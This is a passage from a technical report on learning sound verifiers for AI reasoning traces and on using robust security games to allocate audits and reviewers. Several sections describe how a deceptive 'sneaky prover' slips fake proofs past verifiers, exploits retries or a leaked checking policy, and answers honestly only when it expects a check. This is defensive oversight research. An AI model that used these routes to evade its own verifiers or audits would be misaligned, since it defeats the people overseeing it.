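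### Accepting only what every remaining verifier accepts

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* turns the cautious rule into a learning algorithm that needs only correct proofs as training data:

1. Collect random problems, each with one randomly chosen correct proof.
2. Discard every verifier in V that rejects any of these proofs.
3. Accept a new proof only if every remaining verifier accepts it.

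Suppose V contains a verifier v\* that accepts exactly the correct proofs. It accepts every training proof, so step 2 never discards it. v\* therefore accepts any proof that passes step 3, so that proof is correct. This holds for every problem and any amount of training data, even if the prover knows the full rule.

The training data matter only for completeness. With few examples, many faulty verifiers remain, and any of them can block a correct proof. Balcan and colleagues show that after m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule rejects a random correct proof with probability at most

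$$\frac{|V|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The number of examples needed grows linearly with the size of the class, rather than logarithmically, because any of the 2^|V| subsets of V could be the set of remaining verifiers and the proof has to cover them all. The probability of rejecting a random correct proof is also an upper bound on e_c, since a verifier that accepts no correct proof of a problem must reject a random one (derived here). For a million verifiers, guaranteeing e_c ≤ 0.05 with δ = 0.01 takes about 13.9 million examples, whereas an ordinary learner in the realizable case needed about 370 for an error rate of 0.05.

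### Why the number of examples grows with the class

Balcan and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable in general. Their construction uses a single problem whose possible proofs are divided into N groups. V contains N verifiers, each of which rejects exactly one group. The proofs in one randomly chosen group are faulty, and all others are correct. Each training example is a correct proof, so it rules out at most one verifier.

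- Theorem 4.10 covers learners that must return a member of V. Only one member is sound. After N/2 examples, at least half of the verifiers are still possible, so the learner picks the sound one with probability at most 2/N.
- Theorem 4.11 covers all learners, but requires them to accept at least half of the correct proofs. After N/4 examples, such a learner must accept proofs from at least a third of the groups it has not seen. The faulty group is among these with probability at least 1/3.

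The game requires less than Theorem 4.11 does, because one accepted correct proof per problem is enough. In this construction, a single example suffices for the game (derived here). The algorithm then accepts only the group that contains that example, so both errors are zero.

Requiring exact soundness can still greatly reduce completeness in the game, as another example derived here shows. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of problem, and each problem has one proof in format A and one in format B. The format-A proof is correct for every type except one, where the format-B proof is correct instead. V contains one verifier for each possible exception. After 1,000 random examples, about 37% of the types have not appeared. If the exception is among them, the algorithm rejects every proof for those types, so e_c is about 0.37. A verifier that always accepts format A and always rejects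 format B has e_c = e_s = 0.001. In this case, removing the last 0.001 of soundness error means rejecting correct proofs for more than a third of the problems.

Balcan and colleagues show that the number of examples needed no longer grows linearly with the size of V if, for any two verifiers in V, the verifier that accepts exactly the proofs that both accept is also in V. For instance, take a set of n axioms, and suppose each verifier accepts the proofs that use only axioms from a particular subset. There are 2ⁿ such verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. The learner collects the axioms that appear in correct proofs and rejects any proof that uses others.

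### How the algorithm fails without a perfect verifier

The soundness argument needs a verifier that step 2 never discards. A counterexample derived here uses two verifiers and the same 100 problems, each with one correct proof. The cautious verifier rejects all proofs of the ten twinned problems, the lenient one accepts the indistinguishable pairs, and both are right about the other 90 problems.

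The cautious verifier is sound, so a rule that requires both verifiers to accept would also be sound. But the training data will eventually include a correct proof of a twinned problem. The cautious verifier rejects this proof, so step 2 discards that verifier. Only the lenient verifier remains, and e_s rises from 0 to 0.10. The cautious verifier remains after m examples with probability 0.9^m, which is below 1% at m = 44, so more data makes the failure more likely. If the lenient verifier accepted every proof of every problem, e_s would rise to 1.

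If every verifier in V rejects some correct proof, step 2 may discard them all. The rule then accepts every proof, because no verifier is left to reject one. The paper's appendix uses the same convention when it defines the closure of a set of examples. A designer could instead make the rule reject when no verifiers remain, but this again produces a verifier that rejects everything.

### Reliable agnostic learning

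The algorithm discards verifiers for rejecting correct proofs, although a designer who puts soundness first should discard them for accepting incorrect ones. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, study this goal without assuming that the class contains a perfect classifier. In the terms used here, the false acceptance rate is the probability that a random example is an incorrect proof that the verifier accepts. The false rejection rate is the probability that it is a correct proof that the verifier rejects. With high probability, the learner must return a verifier that meets two conditions:

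- its false acceptance rate is at most ε;
- its false rejection rate is at most ε above that of the best verifier in V that never accepts an incorrect proof.

Kalai and colleagues show that any agnostic learner can achieve this on suitably relabelled data. Keep each "correct" label with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and otherwise change it to "incorrect", and leave the "incorrect" labels alone. A verifier's error on the new data is then

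$$\text{false acceptance rate}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(\text{false rejection rate})+\text{a constant}$$

The constant is the same for every verifier. At ε = 0.05, accepting an incorrect proof counts 40 times as much as rejecting a correct one. A learner within ε²/2 of the lowest error on these data meets both conditions.

With the Hoeffding bound from the previous section, this method needs about 24.5 million examples for a million verifiers at ε = 0.05. A designer who can search the class directly needs far fewer (derived here). The designer discards every verifier that accepts an incorrect proof in the training data, then chooses the one with the fewest false rejections among the rest. The benchmark verifier is never discarded, and about 15,900 examples guarantee both conditions with probability 0.99. For classes too large to search, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021)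 lists practical substitutes, such as giving incorrect examples a much higher weight or accepting only the examples on which a classifier is most confident.

Kalai and colleagues also give a method for learning combinations like the algebra-and-geometry rule above. If a class of classifiers is efficiently learnable in the agnostic sense, the method does nearly as well as the best rule of the form "accept if any of these s classifiers from the class accepts" that has no false acceptances. It trains one classifier, sets aside the examples that classifier accepts, and repeats on the rest.

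The guarantee has two weaknesses for oversight. The first is that the benchmark may be worthless. Kalai and colleagues note that a class always has a member without false acceptances if it contains the classifier that rejects everything, but that classifier may be the only one. In the example with F = 0.000001 and C₀ = 1, the nearly perfect verifier does not qualify as a benchmark if the fake it accepts ever appears in the data, so a learner that rejects everything satisfies the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also define a tolerant version, in which the benchmark may make both kinds of error up to rates the designer sets. This would readmit the nearly perfect verifier, but their efficient algorithm for this version covers only one geometric class of classifiers, under a uniform distribution.

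The more serious weakness is that the guarantee measures false acceptance on random examples. With ε = 0.05, a reliable learner may therefore return the leaky verifier from the previous section, whose soundness error is 1.

### A budget of soundness mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* allows the learner at most k soundness mistakes over a whole sequence of traces, instead of requiring none. An adversary may choose the sequence, and after each verdict the learner finds out whether it was right. The goal is to make as few mistakes in total as possible while staying within the limit on soundness mistakes.

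The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension determines how few mistakes a learner can guarantee when its soundness mistakes are limited to a budget k. It is defined using an adversary that always declares the learner's latest verdict wrong, so each "accept" becomes a soundness mistake and each "reject" a completeness mistake. The adversary's plan is a tree of traces with one branch for each verdict. For each path, some verifier in V must agree with all the declared answers. The dimension for budget k is the largest m for which some tree has at least m mistakes on every complete path with at most k soundness mistakes. By Theorem 2.6, a learner can stay within the budget and make at most m mistakes in total, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

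For finite classes, the paper bounds this dimension in terms of the number of verifiers. The values below are this report's own calculations of the bound for a million verifiers.

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper bound on total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The drop can be even sharper in a particular class. Suppose exactly one of n traces is faulty, and V contains n verifiers, each rejecting a different trace. A learner with no budget has to reject each trace until it has learned that the trace is correct, so it can make n − 1 completeness mistakes. A learner with a budget of one accepts everything, so its only possible mistake is to accept the faulty trace, which identifies the right verifier. In the axiom example, by contrast, perfect soundness requires no extra mistakes, while for one infinite class in the paper, no finite bound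 exists until the budget reaches a certain size.

Budgets also help explain why interactive training can beat learning from recordings of an expert. In the paper's example, the error missing from the recordings is a single faulty step in a very large set. A learner that copies the expert must either reject many unseen steps from this set or risk accepting the faulty one. If it rejects them, its completeness error does not shrink with more data. If it risks accepting the faulty step, its soundness error is of order D/m after m recordings, where D is again the VC dimension. An interactive learner can find the faulty step by making one soundness mistake. Up to logarithmic factors, its soundness error is then of order 1/m and its completeness error of order D/m.

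All these results assume that V contains a perfect verifier. The paper leaves noisy feedback and imperfect classes as open questions. Without the assumption, no finite bound on mistakes can hold in general (derived here). Suppose each round brings a new twinned problem, and the learner bases its verdicts on those of the verifiers in V. The learner must treat the correct proof and its indistinguishable partner alike, so an adversary can always submit the one that makes the verdict wrong. A learner that has used up its soundness budget can only reject, so it makes a completeness mistake every time the correct proof arrives.

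### Abstaining as a third verdict

A verifier that can answer "don't know" need not reject doubtful proofs. Kalai and colleagues build such a classifier from one that almost never accepts wrongly and one that almost never rejects wrongly. The combined classifier returns their verdict when they agree and abstains when they disagree. They prove (Theorem 3) that its error rate is at most ε and that its share of right verdicts is within ε of that of the best error-free combination of this kind from the class.

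In the 100-problem example, the cautious and lenient verifiers disagree only on proofs of the ten twinned problems. The combination abstains on those proofs and gives no wrong verdicts. The error floor e_c + e_s ≥ h still applies (derived here), because a "don't know" on a correct proof counts towards e_c just as a rejection does. But the designer learns which proofs need a human reviewer.

Abstention can also provide protection against proofs unlike any in the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let an adversary who knows the trained classifier choose the test examples freely. A classifier that must always answer cannot cope with this, because the adversary can find one mistake and repeat it. Their algorithm, Rejectron, therefore decides where to abstain only after it has received the whole batch of unlabelled test examples:

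1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with this classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test examples still to be answered.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat the search until no such rival exists.

If the class contains the true rule, that rule agrees with the trained classifier on all the training data. As long as the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule is a rival, so the search continues. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the search takes at most 1/ε rounds. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples each for training and testing, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most about 6% on the batch.

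Applied to the game, the theorem bounds how many fakes the verifier accepts, without anyone having to find the most convincing ones (derived here). If a sneaky prover submits one fake for each of 100,000 problems, the verifier accepts at most about 6% of them. However, the theorem limits abstention only on proofs drawn from the same source as the training data, so if a helpful prover develops a new style, the verifier may abstain on all its correct proofs.

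Without realizability, the true rule may no longer count as a rival. Goldwasser and colleagues assume instead that some rule in the class errs on at most a share η of both the training and the test examples. A weight Λ in the algorithm sets how heavily a rival is penalized for disagreeing with the classifier on training data. If we ignore sampling error (derived here),

$$\text{test errors}+\text{abstentions on ordinary examples}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\eta+2\Lambda\eta+\frac{1}{\Lambda}$$

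A high weight lets the algorithm miss errors, and a low one makes it abstain on ordinary examples. The best choice, Λ = 1/√(2η), makes the last two terms sum to 2√(2η). At η = 0.01 this is about 0.28, even though the best rule errs on only 1% of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee less than order √η. A sneaky prover can also raise η by submitting the proofs on which the best verifier errs.

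### When a sound verifier rejects too much

A sound verifier that rejects everything is useless, but one that rejects many correct proofs does little harm if the prover can try again. *Verify to Amplify* considers a reasoner that has at least a probability α of proposing a correct next step. The verifier checks each proposal, and the system answers "I don't know" if the verifier accepts none within a set number of tries. With α = 0.2 and 20 steps, the reasoner's chance of producing a fully correct trace on its own could be as low as 10⁻¹⁴. With a perfect verifier and up to 39 tries per step, the system succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the verifier is sound but sometimes rejects correct steps, the system answers "I don't know" more often but never returns a faulty trace.

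An untrusted prover can also use retries to search for a fake, as in best-of-n selection, so a designer can allow unlimited retries only if e_s is zero.

Retries also cannot recover the problems counted in e_c, because the verifier accepts none of their correct proofs. Whether losing them is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. *Verify to Amplify* shows that, in the class with a single faulty trace, refusing all risk is the better policy only if one soundness mistake is worse than n − 1 completeness mistakes. With a million verifiers, accepting one fake proof would have to be worse than rejecting 999,999 correct ones.

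The average also doesn't show which problems the designer gives up. Losing 10% of problems may be acceptable if human reviewers can handle them. But if the verifiers fail on those problems because the problems are hard, reviewers may struggle too, and these may be the problems for which the developer most wanted a capable prover.

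## Committing to a checking policy: robust Stackelberg and security games

Human reviewers and strong verifiers are expensive, so a designer can usually apply them to only some proofs. A prover that can predict which proofs will get the expensive check will put its fakes among the others. Airport police have the same problem when they have fewer patrols than terminals, and game theorists study such problems as security games.

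### Random coverage

In a security game, a defender has too few resources to cover every target, and an attacker picks one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines the game by four payoffs per target: what the defender and the attacker each get if the target is covered when attacked, and what each gets if it is not. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. The defender commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not which targets are covered on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

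Police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling patrols this way in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service followed in October 2009, according to *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010).

Randomizing over verifiers works in the same way (derived here). Suppose that on every problem, each of k verifiers accepts exactly one incorrect proof, different for each verifier, and that all of them accept some correct proof. A designer who always uses the same verifier has a soundness error of 1, because the sneaky prover submits the incorrect proof it accepts. If the designer draws one of the k verifiers uniformly at random after the proof arrives, every incorrect proof passes with probability at most 1/k. No other mixture does better, because every mixture uses some verifier with probability at least 1/k, and the prover can submit the incorrect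 proof that verifier accepts.

More generally, if each fake fools at most j of the k verifiers, the uniform mixture has a soundness error of at most j/k. Randomizing doesn't help against a fake that fools all k, such as one indistinguishable from a correct proof that every verifier accepts.

A designer who can run r verifiers per proof can draw r different ones at random and require all of them to accept. A fake proof that fools at most j of the k verifiers then passes with probability at most (j/k)^r. With 100 verifiers and fakes that fool up to 20 of them, the soundness error is 20% with one draw and 0.7% with three. But extra draws reduce completeness. If five of the 100 verifiers reject even the best correct proof, it fails about 14% of the time with three draws.

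This depends on keeping the draw secret and limiting the number of attempts. If the prover sees which verifier the designer has drawn, the soundness error returns to 1. If the prover can retry and the designer draws afresh each time, a fake passes at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For k = 100, that is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Keeping the same verifier for every retry is worse, because the prover can submit the k fakes one after another and is certain to succeed within k attempts.

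### When the follower is only nearly rational

Korzhyk and colleagues use a small game to show what a leader gains by committing. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays a, which gives it a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower responds with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between a and b, the follower gets an expected 0.5 from either action. The leader then gets an expected 2.5 if the follower picks d, but only 0.5 if it picks c.

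The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower picks the action the leader prefers. The usual justification is that the leader can make that action strictly better for the follower by changing its commitment slightly, here by playing b with probability 0.51. This can fail when the follower is risk-sensitive. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives an example in which the favourable response is an even mixture of two actions, but at every other commitment with a unique best response, the follower plays just one of them. No nearby commitment therefore produces a response close to the favourable one.

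A slight change is also too little if the follower makes small mistakes. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower pick any action whose payoff is within δ of its best, and assume it picks the one that is worst for the leader. Write μ for the leader's commitment, and u_l and u_f for the expected payoffs of the leader and the follower. The follower's possible actions are

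$$BR_\delta(\mu)=\Big\{\,j:\; u_f(\mu,j) > \max_{j'} u_f(\mu,j')-\delta\,\Big\}$$

and the leader's robust value is

$$u_{RSE}(\delta)=\max_\mu\;\min_{j\in BR_\delta(\mu)} u_l(\mu,j)$$

A commitment that attains this maximum, together with the follower's worst response for the leader, is a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The strict inequality in the first formula guarantees that such an equilibrium exists. If the set also included actions exactly δ below the best, the leader in some games could approach its best value but never reach it.

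In the small game, the leader can guard against δ = 0.1 by playing b with probability 0.55. Then d earns the follower 0.55 and c earns it 0.45, so c falls just outside the set. The leader gets 2.45, only 0.05 less than with a perfectly rational follower who breaks ties in the leader's favor.

### The δ/Δ bound

How much the leader loses in general depends on how strongly it can steer the follower. The inducibility gap Δ is the largest number such that, for every follower action j, some commitment μ_j makes j better for the follower than every other action by at least Δ. Gan and colleagues prove that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and 0 < δ < Δ, then

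$$u_{RSE}(\delta)\;\ge\; u_{SSE}-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

where u_SSE is the leader's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof constructs a commitment that achieves this.

1. Let μ\* be the leader's commitment in the strong equilibrium and j\* the follower's response. By the definition of Δ, some commitment μ_{j\*} makes j\* better than every other action by at least Δ.
2. Let the leader play μ\* with probability 1 − δ/Δ and μ_{j\*} with probability δ/Δ.
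3. Under μ\*, j\* is at least as good for the follower as any other action. Under μ_{j\*}, it is better by at least Δ. In the mixture it is therefore better by at least (δ/Δ) · Δ = δ, so it is the only action in the follower's set.
4. The leader's payoff from j\* is at least (1 − δ/Δ) · u_SSE, because its payoff under μ_{j\*} cannot be negative. Since u_SSE is at most 1, the loss is at most δ/Δ.

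For example, with δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.25, the leader loses at most 0.20. Step 1 uses only the margin for j\*, the action the leader wants, so the bound also holds if we replace Δ with the largest margin the leader can create for that action. That margin can be much larger than Δ, which depends on the action that is hardest to induce.

The mixture in step 2 is easy to compute, but Gan and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best robust commitment is NP-hard. They also give a game in which neither the strong Stackelberg commitment nor the most cautious one, which guards against every possible action, comes within 1/4 of the robust value.

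Once δ reaches Δ, the guarantee can fail abruptly, and more data may not help. For any number of samples, Gan and colleagues construct a game with δ ≥ Δ in which every learning algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of falling 1/2 short of the robust value.

### Indistinguishable proofs close the gap

In a checking game, the verifier leads and the prover follows by choosing a proof to submit. Suppose the prover's payoff is the probability that its proof is accepted, whether or not the proof is correct, as in the game of Anil and colleagues. If a correct proof z and an incorrect proof z′ of the same problem are indistinguishable, every commitment gives the prover the same payoff for both. No commitment can then make z better for the prover by a positive margin, so Δ is at most zero (derived here). If V contains a verifier that accepts everything, all proofs tie under it, and Δ is exactly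 zero. The bound requires a δ between 0 and Δ, so it does not apply here, no matter how small the prover's mistakes are.

The designer can lose its entire payoff if the prover breaks ties against it. Suppose z and z′ are the only proofs, and the designer gets 1 for accepting the correct one and 0 otherwise. Accepting both proofs yields 1 if the prover breaks the tie in the designer's favour, but every commitment yields 0 if it breaks the tie the other way. Gan and colleagues give an example with the same two values, in which the leader has a single action and the follower is indifferent between its two actions.

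The gap can also be zero for harmless reasons. Two correct proofs that differ only in the name of a variable may get the same score from every verifier, but the designer doesn't care which of them the prover submits. A more useful margin compares correct proofs only with incorrect ones. Consider a single problem, and let the designer's payoff be the acceptance probability if the prover submits a correct proof and 0 if it submits an incorrect one. Let z\* be the correct proof the prover submits in the strong equilibrium, and let Γ be the largest margin by which some commitment scores z\* above every incorrect proof. If 0 < δ < Γ, the designer loses at most δ/Γ + δ (derived here):

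- Mixing in the separating commitment with probability δ/Γ puts z\* at least δ above every incorrect proof, so a prover within δ of its best submits a correct proof. This costs at most δ/Γ, as before.
- The prover may choose a different correct proof, but the verifier accepts that proof with a probability less than δ below that of z\*.

With Γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.15. On a twinned problem, Γ is at most zero for every correct proof, and no such bound is available. With many problems, a single separating commitment has to create the margin on all of them.

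### What ground-truth labels change

Kirchner and colleagues use the true answers to reward provers for keeping to their roles. One reward that meets their conditions is

$$r(v,q)=q\,\big[m+(1-m)\,v\big],\qquad 0<m<1$$

where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 otherwise. A correct solution then earns the helpful prover at least m and an incorrect one earns nothing, even if no verifier can tell the two apart. A helpful prover whose reward on each problem is within δ < m of the best therefore never submits an incorrect solution (derived here).

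A high m keeps the helpful prover correct but gives it little reason to be convincing, because only the share 1 − m of its reward depends on the verifier's score. A shortfall of δ in reward can therefore mean a shortfall of δ/(1 − m) in acceptance probability. At δ = 0.05, that probability may fall by 0.10 if m = 0.5, but by 0.50 if m = 0.9.

Wrong labels shrink the margin between two indistinguishable solutions. If each label is wrong with probability λ, independently of everything else, the lower bound on the margin falls from m to (1 − 2λ)m. With 10% wrong labels and m = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.4.

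Labels affect what the provers submit but do not help the verifier tell proofs apart. The sneaky prover still earns its reward by submitting z′, and the bound e_c + e_s ≥ h still holds. The margin also disappears in deployment, where nobody knows the true answers. A prover that submits correct proofs only when it expects someone to check them against a label earns the same training reward as one that always submits them.

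### Soundness holds against any prover, but completeness does not

Because the soundness error is defined for the worst incorrect proof, a verifier with e_s = 0.05 accepts an incorrect proof on at most 5% of problems, on average, regardless of the prover's goal or how well it optimizes. The bound requires only that the problems come from the same distribution, that the prover cannot see the draw, and that it gets one attempt per problem.

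The completeness error has no such guarantee. A verifier with e_c = 0.05 would accept 95% of the most convincing correct proofs, but a prover can withhold those proofs, write them in a style the verifier rejects, or decline to answer. No checking policy can force an unwilling prover to submit a good proof. A designer can therefore rely on e_s whatever the prover's motives, but e_c matters only if training has produced a prover that tries to convince the verifier of correct answers.

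In work on security games, Pita and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, guarding against followers who respond near-optimally does not lower the leader's payoff. Any mistake that lowers the follower's payoff raises the leader's, so the ordinary optimal commitment is already robust. The sneaky prover and the verifier play such a game over incorrect proofs, but the helpful prover and the verifier share an interest, so the helpful prover's mistakes hurt them both.

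Korzhyk and colleagues study another kind of robustness, to whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy. They prove that a defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if any resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can then use the same strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. In the earlier example with two verifiers fooled by different fakes, choosing each verifier with equal probability is part of a Nash equilibrium in which the sneaky prover also randomizes.

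The result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once. In computer experiments with such attackers, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games. A prover that answers thousands of questions can likewise cheat on many of them at once, so a designer who is unsure what the prover can observe should not assume the result holds.

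### Auditing accepted answers

In deployment, a designer can restore part of the margin that labels provided by auditing a random sample of accepted answers with a more expensive check. The calculations below are derived here. Suppose an honest answer earns the prover 0, an accepted falsehood earns it 1, and a falsehood that an audit catches earns it −4 in total. If the designer audits a share a of accepted answers and an audit catches a falsehood with probability q, the expected payoff of a falsehood is

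$$(1-aq)\cdot 1 + aq\cdot(-4) \;=\; 1-5aq$$

The prover no longer gains from a falsehood once aq reaches 0.20. Perfect audits deter it at an audit rate of 0.20, and audits that catch half of the falsehoods they examine deter it at a rate of 0.40. If audits catch fewer than 20% of the falsehoods they examine, the prover gains from a falsehood even when the designer audits every answer.

At exactly these rates, the prover is indifferent and might still lie. To deter a prover that may choose any action within δ of its best, the designer must lower the payoff of a falsehood to −δ, which requires aq ≥ (1 + δ)/5.

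| Falsehoods an audit catches | Audit rate against an exact best response | Audit rate with a margin of δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.80 | Not possible |
| Under 20% | Not possible | Not possible |

The construction behind the δ/Δ bound gives the same rates. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 shrinks them by a factor of 5, so δ becomes 0.1. Auditing everything makes honesty better than lying by q − 0.2, which is 0.8 for perfect audits. The designer should therefore audit everything with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and otherwise audit at the basic rate of 0.20, for an average rate of 0.30. The relevant margin is 0.8 because the designer only wants to induce honesty. The full inducibility gap, which also covers inducing lying, is only 0.2, because lying is better than honesty by just 0.2 even without audits.

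False alarms raise the required audit rate. If an audit wrongly flags an honest answer with probability f, and the prover then gets −4, honesty earns −4af instead of 0. Deterring an exact best-responder then requires a(5q − 4f) ≥ 1. If audits catch half of all falsehoods and flag 10% of honest answers, the required rate rises from 0.40 to 0.48. At that false-alarm rate, no audit rate works if q is below 0.28.

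In these formulas, q has to be the detection rate for the falsehood the prover chooses, not an average. Suppose audits always catch one kind of falsehood and never catch another. If the two kinds are equally common in the test data, audits will appear to catch half, but the prover will choose the second kind and the audits will not deter it. Repeating an audit helps only if its failures are random, because two audits that miss the same falsehoods catch no more than one does. Two independent audits that each catch 15% of falsehoods together catch about 28%, which brings the required rate down to 0.72.

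Deterrence is also weaker protection than a low soundness error. At any audit rate just high enough to deter lying, audits catch only 20% of falsehoods. If the prover doesn't care about the penalty, or needs to succeed only once, the other 80% go through. The penalty of 4 is an assumption about what the prover's training has taught it to avoid, and the designer may not be able to measure that.

### Mistakes, unknown payoffs and limited observation

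Security researchers have tested similar assumptions on people. Pita and colleagues designed an algorithm, COBRA, for attackers who make small mistakes and see the defender's strategy imperfectly. It maximizes the defender's worst payoff over all responses that give the attacker a payoff within a set tolerance of the best available. It models limited observation by placing the attacker's estimate of the strategy partway between the true probabilities and a uniform distribution, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

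In the experiment, 218 people played 2,960 games in which three guards protected eight doors, modelled on the airport's eight terminals. In one of the four payoff settings, the standard algorithm reached its expected score in only 7.5% to 20% of games, depending on how much the players could observe. A version of COBRA that allowed only for small mistakes reached its expected score in 65% to 70% of games, though that score was lower (−0.36 points instead of 0.39). COBRA scored higher in most conditions, but in one setting with unlimited observation the standard algorithm scored significantly higher than the versions of COBRA first tested.

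Pita and colleagues stress that they cannot prove their strategy optimal against people. COBRA's guarantee holds only if the attacker's mistakes stay within the tolerance and the attacker perceives the defender's strategy as the model assumes. Anchoring is a human bias, and an AI prover may estimate a verifier's behaviour quite differently.

COBRA protects the defender only within its tolerance, beyond which the defender's result can be arbitrarily bad. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) replace this cut-off with a proportional limit. Under their method, MATCH, an attacker's mistake lowers the defender's payoff by at most β times as much as it lowers the attacker's own. The label-based reward above gives the verifier a similar guarantee with β = 1/(1 − m), as long as the helpful prover keeps to its role (derived here).

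Observation noise can matter even if the attacker reasons perfectly. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, by Yin, Jain and colleagues, gives an example in which a defender has one guard for two targets. If the attacker strikes the first target, the defender gets 10 if the guard is there and 0 if not. If it strikes the second, the defender gets 0 if the guard is there and −10 if not. The attacker values both targets equally, so covering each half the time leaves it indifferent. The defender then gets 5 on average if the attacker strikes the first target, but −5 if the attacker sees slightly less coverage on the second and strikes there. If the attacker's estimates can be off by up to 0.1, the defender can ensure that it strikes the first target by covering the second just over 60% of the time. The defender's average payoff is then just under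 4.

The RECON algorithm finds the commitment with the best worst-case payoff for the defender when both the defender's execution and the attacker's observations have bounded errors. In the audit example, suppose audits catch half of all falsehoods, the actual audit rate can fall 0.05 below the planned rate, and the prover can underestimate the actual rate by another 0.05. The designer must then plan a rate of 0.50 instead of 0.40 (derived here).

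The defender may also not know what the attacker wants. Kiekintveld and Kreinovich (2011), in *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume that the defender knows only a range for the attacker's payoff from each successful attack. Their algorithm finds the coverage with the best worst case over these ranges, to within any error the defender chooses. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300. To make this possible, they assume that a failed attack gives both sides a payoff of zero, which rules out penalties like the one in the audit example.

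Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, criticize earlier algorithms for handling uncertainty about the defender's strategy, the attacker's payoffs or the attacker's rationality, but not all of them together. This report's own calculation shows how the uncertainties add up in the audit example. If audits are perfect, but the prover's payoff could be as high as 2 for a successful falsehood and −3 for being caught, the required audit rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40. A margin of δ = 0.5 raises it to 0.50, and a total error of 0.1 in execution and observation raises it to 0.60. With all of these included, no audit rate would be high enough if audits caught only half of all falsehoods.

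A designer could reduce the uncertainty by learning how attackers behave, but that takes data. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* that behavioural models usually assume plenty of data, which may not be available in fields such as wildlife protection. It may not be available in oversight either, because successful deceptions go unrecorded.

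Other papers extend robust commitment to more complicated games. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2017) covers games with several moves, including games against opponents who look only a few steps ahead and evaluate positions in ways the leader does not know exactly. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) covers games with several defenders and calls a solution robust if it remains a solution in every game within a given distance of the assumed one.

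With several followers, the leader must also consider which equilibrium they will settle on. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, warn that the outcome can be disastrous for a leader who assumes it will be the one the leader prefers. They study the leader's value when the followers settle on the approximate equilibrium that is worst for the leader, in the limit as the approximation becomes exact. In the game of Kirchner and colleagues, each prover's reward depends only on its own solution and the verifier's score, so the two provers have nothing to coordinate on. The problem would arise if a designer made several provers' rewards depend on one another, for example by rewarding one for reporting another's mistakes.

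### A proposal to apply security games to AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to decide where to spend limited oversight. Their attackers are mainly people, such as annotators who corrupt training data, or a stand-in for the worst possible failure. They deliberately avoid treating the AI model itself as the strategic player. They suggest three uses:

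- **Training data.** An attacker chooses which human feedback to corrupt, and the defender commits to a random policy for auditing it. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of preference data can noticeably change a model's outputs.
- **Evaluation.** An organization divides human reviewers and weaker models among fields such as coding, medicine and law, which differ in how often failures occur and how much harm they do.
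- **Deployment.** A company decides which of its models should handle which tasks, expecting failures or attacks where it has assigned the less capable ones.

The paper sets out a research agenda and offers no new theorems or experiments. For training data, Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker observes the defender's strategy. They defend this assumption as cautious, since a policy that works when partly leaked should also work when it has not leaked.

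A small example, derived here, shows how such a game could help with the evaluation problem. Suppose an undetected failure does 1 unit of harm in coding and 4 in medicine, and a single reviewer catches every failure in whichever field they check. If the reviewer always checks medicine, an attacker can do 1 unit of harm in coding. If the reviewer splits the time evenly, the attacker can do 2 units of expected harm in medicine. Checking medicine 80% of the time and coding 20% limits the expected harm to 0.8 in either field.

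If the reviewer catches only half of the failures in medicine, the best policy is to check medicine all the time, and the attacker can still do 2 units of harm. The best allocation of checks therefore depends on the reviewer's detection rates as well as the harms. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and there is no common framework for representing them as a defender's resources. Kim and colleagues list this as an open problem.

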